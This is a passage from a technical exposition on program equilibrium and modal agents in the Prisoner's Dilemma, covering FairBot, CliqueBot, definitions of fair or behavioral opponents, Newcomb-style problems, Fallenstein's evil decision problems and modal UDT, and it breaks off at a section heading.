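LaVictoire and colleagues also consider a CliqueBot with a list of approved programs. The programs on the list have to cooperate back, and the list's author has to know about them in advance. Without such lists, LaVictoire and colleagues expect a population of CliqueBots to resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

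CliqueBot can still be a good program to submit. If your opponent submits it, you get 2 by submitting the same code and at most 1 by submitting anything else, because CliqueBot defects against every other program. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a term from Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that Tennenholtz used programs that compare code to prove a much more general result. Payoffs that players could produce by choosing their strategies independently can be reached in a program equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to, which is 1 in our table. The programs reward the agreed text and punish any other, so the players must settle on the exact text beforehand.

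### Opponents that single out one program

For any agent X, there is an opponent E, with formula x ≠ ⌜X⌝, that cooperates with every agent except X. Barasz and colleagues use E to show that no agent is best against all opponents.

To see why, let X⁺ be a copy of X with a redundant clause, such as "and 0 = 0". The clause changes X's code but not its behavior, so X and X⁺ choose the same action against E. E cooperates with X⁺ and defects against X.

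| | X's score against E | X⁺'s score against E |
|---|---|---|
| **X and X⁺ cooperate** | 0 | 2 |
| **X and X⁺ defect** | 1 | 3 |

The copy scores 2 points more in either case. For any agent X we propose as the best, there is an opponent E that gives some other agent a higher score. This is as true of a very clever program as of DefectBot, because E's move does not depend on how X chooses.

E is not behavioral, since it treats X and X⁺ differently, so we can avoid this particular argument by counting only matches against behavioral opponents. There may still be no agent that does best against all of them. For example, TrollBot is behavioral, but it defects against agents because they defect against DefectBot.

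The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem in decision theory. A very reliable predictor called Omega offers an agent two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only box B, and is otherwise empty. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, so the agent should take both boxes, because the money is already in place. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the agent should take only box B. A TDT agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside Omega's prediction.

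The LessWrong contributor drnickbone described a variant named Discrimination in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012). Box A still contains $1,000. Box B is empty if Omega detects that the agent is running TDT, and otherwise contains $1 million. An agent running TDT can get at most $1,000, while any other agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Two agents can therefore take the same boxes and receive amounts that differ by $1 million.

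Drnickbone calls this problem clearly unfair. A commenter on the post gives an even sillier example, "Alphabetic Decision Theory", which describes each option in words and picks the first alphabetically. An Omega that gave $1,000 to followers of this theory and tortured everybody else would make it the winning theory. Such a problem is easy to invent for any theory, so we learn very little about a theory from its success in one.

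Another commenter points out that an agent still has to get as much as it can in an unfair problem. An agent running TDT should at least take box A in the Discrimination problem, and X should defect against E and collect its 1 point. The commenter calls these problems unfair because the most a given agent can win is less than the most that some other agent can win.

E responds to an exact text, so X could escape by adding a redundant clause. In Discrimination, Omega responds to a decision procedure, which many texts can implement, so an agent could not escape by renaming variables. But Omega still does not respond to behavior alone. Suppose there were only finitely many decision problems, and a program stored TDT's answer to each in a table. This program would act exactly like one running TDT, but it would only be looking up answers, so Omega would fill its box B.

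drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* counts a problem as fair if the reward depends only on the agent's choices in that problem, not on how the agent reaches them or what it would choose in other problems. The condition about other problems is stricter than anything in the definition of a behavioral agent. PrudentBot violates it by rewarding opponents for what they do to DefectBot. Fallenstein's definition of a fair problem also depends only on the action taken in the problem itself.

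### JustBot

Not every agent that looks at a third party's match is as easy to classify as PrudentBot. JustBot, an agent that Barasz and colleagues invented to illustrate a different problem for the idea of a best agent, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. For every agent X:

- PA ⊢ [JustBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]
- PA ⊢ [FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

The right-hand sides are identical, so JustBot and FairBot are behaviorally equivalent. They differ in how they refer to FairBot's code. FairBot has to refer to its own code, which takes the diagonal lemma, whereas JustBot can have FairBot's Gödel number written into it. R is related to CliqueBot in the same way.

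An opponent can exploit JustBot because JustBot never looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with JustBot. For example, the opponent F cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against every other program. PA can prove that F cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with F. F defects because JustBot's code differs from FairBot's, so JustBot scores 0 and F scores 3.

No behavioral agent, and therefore no modal agent, can defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates with it. Suppose JustBot cooperates with a behavioral agent Z. Then PA proves that Z cooperates with FairBot. Since FairBot and JustBot are equivalent, PA also proves that Z treats them alike, and therefore that Z cooperates with JustBot. If PA is sound, Z does cooperate with JustBot.

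The same reasoning gives a more general result. Let X and X′ be behaviorally equivalent, and let Z be a behavioral opponent. Then:

1. PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ [X′(Z) = C], because X and X′ are equivalent.
2. PA ⊢ [Z(X) = C] ↔ [Z(X′) = C], because Z is behavioral.

If PA is sound, X and X′ therefore get the same score against Z, so a behavioral opponent can reward or punish an agent only for its behavior. Against opponents that respond to the code itself, rewriting a program can change even whether it is exploitable. For example, FairBot is unexploitable and JustBot is not.

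JustBot is safe against behavioral agents because it is equivalent to FairBot. If its definition used CooperateBot instead of FairBot, the resulting agent J would cooperate with X if PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot, and a modal agent could exploit it. One such agent, A, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot. CooperateBot provably cooperates with PrudentBot, so A provably cooperates with CooperateBot, and J cooperates with A. But PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so PA has no proof that it cooperates, and J defects against PrudentBot. PA therefore has no proof that J cooperates with PrudentBot, and A defects against J.

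### A test that only seems to be about behavior

It is tempting to think that an agent must be behavioral if it considers only proofs about its opponent's actions. The next example, which follows from the definitions and does not come from any of the works named so far, shows that this is wrong. Let T be an agent that cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with itself:

PA ⊢ [T(X) = C] ↔ □[X(X) = C].

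T is not behavioral, even though its definition does not mention variable names, length or any other feature of X's code. CliqueBot (K) provably cooperates with itself, so T cooperates with K. R cooperates only with K's code, so R provably defects against itself, and T defects against R if PA is consistent. But K and R are behaviorally equivalent. If PA is sound, it does not prove that T treats K and R alike, because it proves that T cooperates with K and would then also prove, falsely, that T cooperates with R.

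The table of the three CliqueBot programs shows what goes wrong. T uses the diagonal entries, where each program meets itself. K and R have identical rows, but their diagonal entries are in different columns. Rewriting K as R changes both the program T is applied to and the code that program receives as input. When an opponent reads code, the change in input can affect the result.

This also explains why T is not a modal agent. A modal agent's move depends on how its opponent plays against a fixed list of agents, while T's move depends on how its opponent plays against a copy of that opponent, an agent that changes from match to match.

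The problem disappears if all of T's opponents are behavioral. Suppose that X and X′ are behaviorally equivalent and that X is behavioral. Then:

1. PA ⊢ [X(X) = C] ↔ [X(X′) = C], because X is behavioral.
2. PA ⊢ [X(X′) = C] ↔ [X′(X′) = C], because X and X′ are equivalent.
3. PA ⊢ □[X(X) = C] ↔ □[X′(X′) = C], from lines 1 and 2 by the substitution lemma.
4. PA ⊢ [T(X) = C] ↔ [T(X′) = C], by the definition of T.

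So in a tournament of modal agents, T treats equivalent opponents alike, and none of them can score more against T by rewriting its code. T fails the definition only because the definition covers every agent, including CliqueBot. Whether T should count as a fair opponent in practice depends on which programs it could face.

### No algorithm can recognize behavioral agents

T shows that we can misjudge an agent by looking at its definition. No program can correctly determine, for every agent, whether the agent is behavioral by reading its code.

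Fix an agent W. For each sentence S of arithmetic, let X_S be the agent whose formula is "S, and x is the code of W". Then X_S is behavioral exactly when PA refutes S.

- Suppose that PA refutes S. Then PA proves that X_S defects against everyone. X_S therefore treats all opponents alike, so it is behavioral.
- Suppose that X_S is behavioral. Let W⁺ be W with a redundant clause, so that W and W⁺ are behaviorally equivalent but have different code. PA proves that X_S cooperates with W if and only if S, and that X_S defects against W⁺. Since X_S is behavioral, PA also proves that it treats W and W⁺ alike. So PA proves that S is false.

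An algorithm that recognized behavioral agents would therefore also decide, for every sentence S, whether PA refutes S. No algorithm can do this. Take any algorithm that always answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether PA refutes a given sentence. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S such that PA proves that S holds if and only if the algorithm answers "yes" to S. Since the algorithm halts on S, PA can prove which answer it gives. If the answer is "yes", PA proves S and, being consistent, does not refute it. If the answer is "no", PA refutes S. The algorithm is wrong in both cases.

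PA always proves or refutes the sentence S on which the algorithm fails. So no algorithm can succeed, even if we allow it to make mistakes about undecided sentences. This means that no algorithm can reliably distinguish agents that provably cooperate only with W's exact code from agents that provably always defect.

Logicians call PA *effectively inseparable* because, given any such algorithm, we can compute a sentence on which it fails. Kurahashi and Visser list many theories with this property, from ones much weaker than PA up to ZF, a standard system of set theory. Replacing PA with a stronger theory that has this property would therefore not help.

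Modal form avoids the problem because, by Theorem 4.8, any agent built from a fully modalized formula and a list of simpler modal agents is behavioral. We only have to check that every variable is inside a □ and that the agents on the list have lower rank. But no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary piece of code is equivalent to something in this form. For example, X_S is a modal agent exactly when PA refutes S. In that case it has DefectBot's formula, ⊥, and otherwise it is not even behavioral.

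Cooper and colleagues take a comparable step in their work on programs that use random numbers. They want to know whether a program's output depends on its private random numbers. No algorithm can always answer this, because Rice's theorem makes every nontrivial question about what programs compute undecidable. So they check instead whether the program reads those numbers. A program that reads them but ignores them fails the check, even though its output does not depend on them.

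Modal form also leaves out some behavioral agents, such as one that cooperates with everyone if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, and otherwise defects against everyone. This agent is behavioral because it ignores its opponent. If it were modal, its action against CooperateBot would be equivalent to a modal formula without variables. The truth value of such a formula is constant from some level on, so some PA+n would prove or refute that ZFC is consistent. No PA+n can do either if ZFC is consistent and PA is sound. ZFC proves everything that PA+n proves about numbers, so if PA+n proved that ZFC is consistent, ZFC would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

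## Provable behavior and actual behavior

The agent that cooperates with everyone if ZFC is consistent raises a problem for the 2014 definition of a behavioral agent. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, this agent makes the same move as CooperateBot in every match. But PA cannot prove that it does, so the two are not behaviorally equivalent, and a behavioral opponent may treat them differently. FairBot, for example, cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against the other agent, because PA cannot prove that the other agent will cooperate.

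FairBot responds only to behavior if "behavior" means what PA can prove an agent does, but not if it means what the agent actually does. Barasz and colleagues used the first meaning. Fallenstein's later definition uses the second, so FairBot does not satisfy it.

### Universes with a slot for an agent

Fallenstein's definition covers decision problems in general, including matches between two programs. It describes both the agent and its surroundings by formulas of GL.

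- A *modal universe* is a list of formulas without variables, one for each possible outcome, ordered from best to worst.
- A *modal decision problem*, P(a), is a universe with a slot for an agent. Its formulas may contain variables for the agent's actions.
- A *modal decision theory*, T(u), is an agent with a slot for a universe. It has one formula for each action, and its variables stand for the outcomes.

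GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true, so that there is always one action and one outcome. If the agent has only two actions, a single variable a is enough, with a for the first action and ¬a for the second.

The formulas of a decision theory must be fully modalized, so the agent's action can depend only on what PA proves about the universe, but a decision problem has no such restriction, and its universe can depend on what the agent does. Because the decision theory is fully modalized, the fixed point theorem gives a single result for every pairing, as it does for two modal agents. The agent's action is the solution A of A ↔ T(P(A)), and the outcome is P(A).

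Newcomb's problem is a simple example. Let a mean that the agent takes only box B, and suppose that Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent. Box B is then full exactly when a is true, so the agent gets $1 million if a and $1,000 if ¬a. Suppose the agent's decision theory is "take only box B if PA proves that I will get $1 million, and otherwise take both". The payoffs and this decision theory together give a ↔ □a, which is the equation for FairBot playing against itself. By Löb's theorem, the agent takes only box B and gets $1 million.

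Omega could also look for a PA proof that the agent will take only box B, and fill the box if such a proof exists. The box is then full exactly when □a holds, rather than when a holds. We can say that an environment *runs* an agent if the outcome depends on a itself, and *predicts* the agent if the outcome depends on whether a is provable.

### Same action, same outcome

**Definition.** A modal decision problem P is *provably extensional* if GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

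Here P(a) ↔ P(b) means that each formula in the first list is equivalent to the corresponding formula in the second. So GL must prove that if two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome. By Solovay's theorem, this holds exactly when PA proves the implication for every choice of sentences a and b.

A problem that only runs its agent always meets the condition, because every variable is outside the boxes and the implication is then a law of ordinary propositional logic. In the version of Newcomb's problem where Omega runs the agent, for example, the implication reduces to the fact that if a and b are equivalent, so are ¬a and ¬b.

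The substitution lemma does not show that every problem is provably extensional, although it allows us to replace a sentence by a provably equivalent one even inside a □. The lemma is a rule of inference that takes a *proof* of a ↔ b and gives a proof of P(a) ↔ P(b). Provable extensionality is a single implication that GL must prove, and its "if" part requires only that a ↔ b be true. Löb's first condition differs in the same way from the sentence φ → □φ, which PA does not prove in general.

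Fallenstein gives a counterexample with P(a) = □a, taking ⊤ for a and ¬□⊥ for b. If the problem were provably extensional, GL would prove

(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥).

The left-hand side is equivalent to ¬□⊥. Since □⊤ is a theorem, the right-hand side is equivalent to □¬□⊥. The formula reduces to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which means "if PA is consistent, then PA proves its own consistency". This is false by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and GL proves only true statements, so GL does not prove the formula.

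In the version of Newcomb's problem where Omega looks for a proof, the same two formulas describe two agents. The first always takes only box B and gets $1 million. The second takes only box B if PA is consistent, and otherwise takes both. Since PA is consistent, the second agent also takes only box B, but Omega finds no proof that it will, so box B is empty and the agent gets nothing.

A lemma that Barasz and colleagues take from the logician Per Lindström shows exactly how far apart the two standards are. For every modal formula P,

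GL ⊢ [(a ↔ b) ∧ □(a ↔ b)] → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Any modal problem gives two agents the same outcome if they take the same action and PA proves that they do. Fallenstein's condition drops the requirement of proof, □(a ↔ b), so a problem that predicts its agent may fail the condition.

### FairBot against a consistency-dependent cooperator

A Prisoner's Dilemma against a fixed opponent is a decision problem with four outcomes. Let a mean that our agent cooperates, and let o(a) be the formula for the opponent's cooperation. Our agent scores 3 if ¬a ∧ o(a), 2 if a ∧ o(a), 1 if ¬a ∧ ¬o(a), and 0 if a ∧ ¬o(a). If two agents take the same action, they get the same score exactly when the opponent makes the same move against both. The problem is therefore provably extensional if and only if

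GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (o(a) ↔ o(b)).

For FairBot, o(a) is □a, the formula in the counterexample, so Fallenstein's two formulas give two opponents for FairBot. This match follows from the definitions and does not come from Fallenstein's work. One opponent is CooperateBot, with formula ⊤. The other, which we can call ConsistencyBot, has formula ¬□⊥ and cooperates with everyone if PA is consistent. FairBot's action is □⊤ against CooperateBot and □¬□⊥ against ConsistencyBot.

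| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against CooperateBot | C | C | C |
| ConsistencyBot | D | C | C |
| FairBot against ConsistencyBot | C | D | D |

CooperateBot and ConsistencyBot both cooperate with everyone. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which scores 2, and defects against ConsistencyBot, which scores 0.

FairBot does not violate the 2014 definition here, because PA cannot prove that the two opponents act alike. But FairBot fails Fallenstein's definition, because two opponents that take the same action against it get different scores.

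FairBot defects against ConsistencyBot even though PA does not prove that ConsistencyBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish three easily confused statements: that a sentence has no proof, that its negation has a proof, and that there is a proof that the sentence has no proof. If the system is sound, the second and third each imply the first, but the first implies neither. For the sentence "ConsistencyBot cooperates", only the first is true of PA. FairBot defects because it treats all sentences without a proof the same way.

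We can do the same to any agent Y by adding the clause "and PA is consistent" to its formula. Since PA is consistent, the new agent makes the same moves as Y. But PA cannot prove that the new agent cooperates with anyone, because that would also prove that PA is consistent. So FairBot defects against the new agent, even if FairBot cooperates with Y. PrudentBot and TrollBot defect too, since each requires a PA proof that its opponent cooperates with somebody.

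The clause "and 0 = 0" that we added to an agent's code earlier makes no difference to any of these opponents. Both clauses are true, but only "0 = 0" is provable in PA.

### Only indifferent modal agents are extensional

FairBot is not unusual, because a modal agent is provably extensional as an opponent only if it ignores whom it is playing. The levels give a short proof of this, and that proof also does not come from any of the works named here.

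Let o(a) be a fully modalized formula that meets Fallenstein's condition, and let a and b be the actions of any two modal agents. These are formulas without variables. Choose a level n, and let c be a formula that has b's value at level n and a's value at every other level. Such a formula exists because we can write "this is level n" in GL, using n + 1 boxes in a row. For example, □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥ is true at level 1 and nowhere else. Then:

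1. o(a) and o(c) have the same value at level n. Every variable in o is inside a □, so the value of o at level n depends only on lower levels, where a and c agree.
2. o(c) and o(b) have the same value at level n. Here c and b agree, and a theorem of GL such as Fallenstein's condition is true at every level.
3. So o(a) and o(b) have the same value at level n.

Since n could be any level, o(a) and o(b) are provably equivalent, so the opponent makes the same move against both agents, whatever they do. The argument also works for formulas that refer to third parties, if we change all the variables at once.

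CooperateBot, DefectBot and ConsistencyBot are therefore fair opponents by both definitions. FairBot, PrudentBot, TrollBot and every other modal agent whose move depends on its opponent are fair by the 2014 definition but unfair by Fallenstein's.

Fallenstein's condition still requires GL to prove the implication, so an opponent can fail the condition even if it never actually treats two agents differently. Suppose an opponent cooperates exactly when PA proves that we cooperate and PA proves its own inconsistency, so that o(a) is □a ∧ □□⊥. If PA is sound, this opponent always defects. But at level 1, where □□⊥ is still true, it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against ConsistencyBot, although both of them cooperate at that level. GL therefore does not prove that the opponent treats them alike.

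### A standard that depends on the theory

Suppose FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it immediately proves that ConsistencyBot cooperates. This version of FairBot cooperates with both CooperateBot and ConsistencyBot.

That does not make it a fair opponent by Fallenstein's definition, because we can repeat the construction with a stronger consistency statement. The FairBot that uses PA+1 defects against an agent that cooperates with everyone if PA+1 is consistent, because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. The next table extends the pattern. Each column's agent actually cooperates with everyone, and the entries are FairBot's moves.

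| FairBot searches in | CooperateBot | Cooperates if PA is consistent | Cooperates if PA+1 is consistent | Cooperates if PA+2 is consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PA** | C | D | D | D |
| **PA+1** | C | C | D | D |
| **PA+2** | C | C | C | D |

If we replace PA with PA+1 throughout the definition of a behavioral agent, CooperateBot and ConsistencyBot become equivalent, so FairBot is no longer behavioral, although its code is unchanged. A FairBot that uses PA+1 is behavioral under this new definition, but not under one that uses PA+2. Whether an agent is behavioral therefore depends on the theory in the definition, which is PA in the 2014 standard.

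For any one match between modal agents, some PA+n is strong enough to prove the result, as a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* notes for modal formulas in general. But no single n is enough for all matches, as the table suggests, so we can't avoid this by choosing one very strong PA+n.

The strength we need also depends on more than which system the agents use. Suppose an opponent cooperates if and only if PA+100 is inconsistent. Since PA+100 is consistent, this opponent defects against everyone. FairBot, searching in plain PA, finds no proof that the opponent cooperates, so it defects too. But PA+100 cannot prove that FairBot defects. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA+100 is inconsistent. As a formula, this condition is one □ for FairBot's proof search, then the 101 boxes that express the inconsistency of PA+100, then ⊥. PA+102 is the weakest system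 in the series that refutes it.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an environment in which PA+100 fails to predict an agent that chooses by searching for proofs about the outcomes of its actions. The agent searches only in systems weaker than PA+100, but its choice depends on what PA+100 proves.

The post also suggests a stronger kind of predictor, which uses PA together with all true Π₁ sentences. A Π₁ sentence states that every number has some property that a computer can check one number at a time. "PA+1 is consistent" is an example, since it means no number encodes a PA+1 proof of a contradiction.

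A FairBot with all these axioms would respond to what modal agents actually do, because a modal agent's move depends only on whether certain proofs exist, and the added axioms settle every such question. But no program can list the true Π₁ sentences, so no program could carry out this FairBot's search.

### Four ways to count two opponents as the same

We can compare the standards by asking when an agent must treat two opponents alike. The table lists the relations from finest to coarsest. Each relation after the first equates every pair of opponents that the one above it equates, and some others.

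| Two opponents count as the same if | New pair | Agents that respect this relation and no coarser one |
|---|---|---|
| they have the same code | | CliqueBot |
| PA proves that they act alike against each opponent | CliqueBot (K) and R | FairBot, PrudentBot, TrollBot |
| they actually act alike against every opponent | CooperateBot and ConsistencyBot | V |
| they take the same action in this match | CooperateBot and TrollBot, playing V | M, CooperateBot, DefectBot |

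An agent respects a relation if it makes the same move against any two opponents that the relation treats as the same. The coarser the relation an agent has to respect, the fewer differences between opponents it may respond to. The 2014 definition corresponds to the second row and Fallenstein's to the fourth. The FairBots that use PA+1, PA+2 and so on fall between the second and third rows.

E, which defects against one exact program, belongs in the first row with CliqueBot. T, which checks whether its opponent provably cooperates with itself, also belongs there because it treats K and R differently.

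V and M run their opponents. V cooperates with an opponent if and only if that opponent actually defects against DefectBot. V respects the third relation, because opponents that act alike in every match act alike against DefectBot. But it does not respect the fourth. CooperateBot and TrollBot both cooperate with V, but V cooperates only with TrollBot, because TrollBot defects against DefectBot and CooperateBot does not. M does whatever its opponent actually does in their match and responds to nothing else.

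We proved earlier that M cannot exist if it must handle every possible opponent, because no formula can return the actual move of each one. M can exist if its opponents are limited to modal agents whose code is in a standard modal form. PA cannot define truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but it can define truth for sentences up to a fixed complexity, and the sentences describing these agents' moves stay within such a bound. The same restriction on opponents makes V possible.

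Without such a restriction, no agent belongs in the third row, and only agents that ignore their opponents belong in the fourth. This follows from an argument like the one behind Rice's theorem. Suppose that an agent N respects actual equivalence, and that N cooperates with some agent Y and defects against another agent Y′. By the diagonal lemma, there is an agent Z that

- plays like Y′ against everyone if N cooperates with Z, and
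- plays like Y against everyone if N defects against Z.

If N cooperates with Z, then Z actually acts like Y′, so N should defect against Z. If N defects against Z, then Z actually acts like Y, so N should cooperate with Z. Both cases are impossible, so N must make the same move against everyone.

FairBot avoids the contradiction because it does not respect actual equivalence. Let N be FairBot, Y be CooperateBot and Y′ be DefectBot. Then Z cooperates with everyone if FairBot defects against Z. If z is the sentence that Z cooperates, then z ↔ ¬□z, whose solution is ¬□⊥, so Z is ConsistencyBot defined in another way. FairBot defects against Z even though Z actually acts like CooperateBot, with which FairBot cooperates.

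### Why both players cannot respond to actual actions

Even if the right class of opponents lets one player respond to the other's actual move, both players cannot do so at once. An agent that responds only to the opponent's actual move must either copy it or do the opposite, unless the agent always makes the same move.

Let p mean that the first player cooperates and q that the second does. If each player copies the other's move, then p ↔ q and q ↔ p, which reduces to p ↔ p. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy this, and the rules don't determine which occurs. If each does the opposite of the other's move, the equation is again p ↔ p, but now exactly one player cooperates, and it could be either. If the first copies and the second does the opposite, then p ↔ q and q ↔ ¬p, which gives p ↔ ¬p and has no solution.

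These equations are the old paradoxes of the "truth-teller", a sentence that asserts its own truth, and the "liar", a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. Barasz and colleagues point out the same difficulty in an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in which programs condition their moves on each other's outputs and a model checker looks for consistent combinations. There are often several such combinations, or none.

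If either player predicts the other instead of running it, the equation has a box around p or q, and the fixed point theorem gives a unique solution.

| First player | Second player | Equation | Result (first player, second player) |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies by running | copies by running | p ↔ p | two solutions |
| copies by running | copies by predicting | p ↔ □p | C, C |
| copies by running | does the opposite by running | p ↔ ¬p | no solution |
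| copies by running | does the opposite by predicting | p ↔ ¬□p | C, C |
| copies by predicting | does the opposite by running | p ↔ □¬p | D, C |

The equation in the second row goes back to 1952, when Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Löb proved his theorem in answering that question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Such a sentence is provable and therefore true, whereas the truth-teller sentence ("This sentence is true") could be true or false.

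The prediction can be wrong even when the result is unique. In the fourth row, the second player is supposed to do the opposite of the first, yet both cooperate. The second cooperates because PA does not prove that the first will cooperate, and the first copies the second's move. In the last row, FairBot, the first player, defects against an opponent that cooperates.

Random choice is an exception to the mirror argument. Levine describes programs that usually run their opponent's code but, with some small probability, act without running it. Suppose two programs each cooperate outright with probability ε, and otherwise run the other and copy the result. If p and q are now their probabilities of cooperating, then p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p. For any ε above zero, the only solution is p = q = 1, so both cooperate. The chain of simulations also ends with probability 1, because each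 step has probability ε of ending it. But each simulated copy makes its own random draws, so a program learns about its opponent's probabilities, and not necessarily about the opponent's action in the actual game.

When two deterministic programs depend on each other, at least one has to predict the other. In Fallenstein's framework, the agent must predict the universe, and the universe can run the agent. This suits a single agent facing an environment. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two modal agents, both players predict, and each is an extensional opponent only if it ignores the other. Fallenstein's optimality result for modal UDT, a decision theory that searches for proofs about its own outcomes, therefore does not automatically apply to such matches. LaVictoire later found two simple predicting environments such that no modal decision theory does best in both.

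## The best play when only the action taken matters

In a provably extensional problem, each action has one fixed outcome, whoever takes it, so at least one action is best for everyone. No modal decision theory can find a best action in every such problem. For any one of these problems, though, modal UDT finds a best action if its proof system is strong enough.

### Omega simulates a TDT agent

The difficulty first appeared in an informal example, Problem 1 in drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT*. Omega offers you box A, which contains $1,000, and box B. Before you arrived, Omega simulated an agent running TDT in this same problem. If the simulated agent took only box B, Omega put $1 million in box B. If it took both boxes, Omega left box B empty. Omega tells you all this, but not what the simulated agent chose.

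| You take | Simulated agent took only box B | Simulated agent took both |
|---|---|---|
| **only box B** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent running TDT reasons that it and the simulated agent will choose alike, since both run the same procedure. It can get only $1,000,000 by taking box B or $1,000 by taking both boxes, so it takes only box B. Any other agent can follow this reasoning, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. If box A held nearly $1 million, the other agents would win almost twice as much as TDT.

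Drnickbone considers Problem 1 fair because the reward depends only on which boxes you take. The boxes have the same contents for every visitor, whereas in Discrimination Omega fills box B according to who is choosing. TDT does worse in Problem 1 because it doesn't take the $1,000.

The four payoffs have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with taking both boxes as defection and a full box B as the opponent's cooperation. Omega then makes the same move against everyone, the one a TDT agent would make against Omega. An opponent that ignores whom it is playing is fair by both the 2014 definition and Fallenstein's.

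One commenter suggests that some TDT agents could do better by taking both boxes. Suppose Alice and Bob are TDT programs that differ only in a comment containing their names, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice's code. Bob can see that he is not the simulated program, so he can take both boxes and get $1,001,000, while Alice still gets $1 million.

Drnickbone sees two difficulties with such escapes. If variants of TDT treat their choices as separate whenever their code differs, they may stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and end up like CliqueBots. Bob also faces his own version of Problem 1, in which Omega simulates Bob.

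### Evil decision problems

Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem about modal decision theories. For every such theory T, there is a provably extensional problem in which T gets the second-best outcome and some other modal theory gets the best. Fallenstein calls this the "evil" problem for T.

To keep the formulas short, let T choose between two actions, with a for action 1 and ¬a for action 2. In the evil problem, an agent gets the second-best outcome if it does what T would do there, and the best outcome if it does anything else. If b is T's action, the outcomes are:

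- F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b), for the best outcome
- F₂(a, b) = a ↔ b, for the second-best outcome

If the problem has further outcomes, their formulas are ⊥, so they never occur.

We need b to be T's action in the very problem we are constructing. The fixed point theorem supplies a formula B, without variables, such that

GL ⊢ B ↔ T(F₁(B, B), F₂(B, B)).

The evil problem P(a) consists of F₁(a, B) and F₂(a, B). It has the properties we want:

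1. P is a decision problem, because exactly one of a ↔ B and ¬(a ↔ B) is true.
2. P is provably extensional, because a never occurs inside a □.
3. T's action in P is B. T's action is the unique solution of A ↔ T(P(A)), and B is a solution, since P(B) consists of F₁(B, B) and F₂(B, B).
4. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, because B ↔ B is true.
5. A theory that always takes the action T does not take gets the best outcome.

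The winning theory in line 5 needs no reasoning, because its formula is just ⊤ or ⊥, whichever differs from B's actual truth value.

F₁(B, B) is a contradiction and F₂(B, B) is a tautology, so by the substitution lemma B is equivalent to T(⊥, ⊤), which does not refer to B. T(⊥, ⊤) is the action T takes in a universe where the second-best outcome is certain. PA proves that T will get the second-best outcome in its evil problem, so T cannot reach the best one by reasoning.

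The argument does not need provability logic. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a version for any decision theory that a universe can compute. You may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box. The opaque box is empty if a theory called XDT permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise it contains $2,000.

| | XDT agent gets | Agent that does the opposite gets |
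|---|---|---|
| **XDT permits only the $1,000 box** | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| **XDT permits only the opaque box** | $0 | $1,000 |

Each time, the XDT agent gets $1,000 less. If XDT permits both choices, the opaque box is empty, and an agent that always takes the $1,000 does at least as well as any XDT agent that sometimes takes the other box. Skalse points out that whoever sets up the boxes only has to compute XDT's recommendation and does not need to know who will be choosing.

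These results limit a hope that decision theorists expressed after drnickbone's post. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a theory called FDT, concedes that no theory wins in all settings, but suggests that one general-purpose theory might match or beat all rivals in fair dilemmas, "if a satisfactory notion of 'fairness' can be formalized". Under Fallenstein's notion, no modal decision theory can do this. If Omega simulates an FDT agent in Problem 1, FDT also loses $1,000 in a problem that is fair by drnickbone's standard.

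### Modal UDT

Although no modal theory is best on every provably extensional problem, Fallenstein proved that modal UDT comes close in a precise sense. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, and Vladimir Slepnev, who introduced FairBot, gave the modal version. It has the following algorithm:

1. Take the outcomes in order, from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in order. If PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome", take the action and stop.
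3. If the search ends without finding a proof, take action 1.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* writes modal UDT as a program with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a proof exists. The program uses the oracle only to check provability, so we can translate its choice into a fully modalized formula.

For example, suppose a universe pays 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. Let a mean that the agent takes action 1 and u that it gets 10, so u ↔ a. The agent first looks for a proof of a → u. This sentence is equivalent to a → a, which PA proves, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

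An "if" statement with a false first half is true, so if PA proved that the agent will not take some action, it would also prove that taking this action leads to any outcome, including the best one. Such a proof does no harm to modal UDT if PA is sound. If the search reached this action, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So the search must have stopped earlier, at another action that leads to the best outcome.

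### How modal UDT fails on its evil problem

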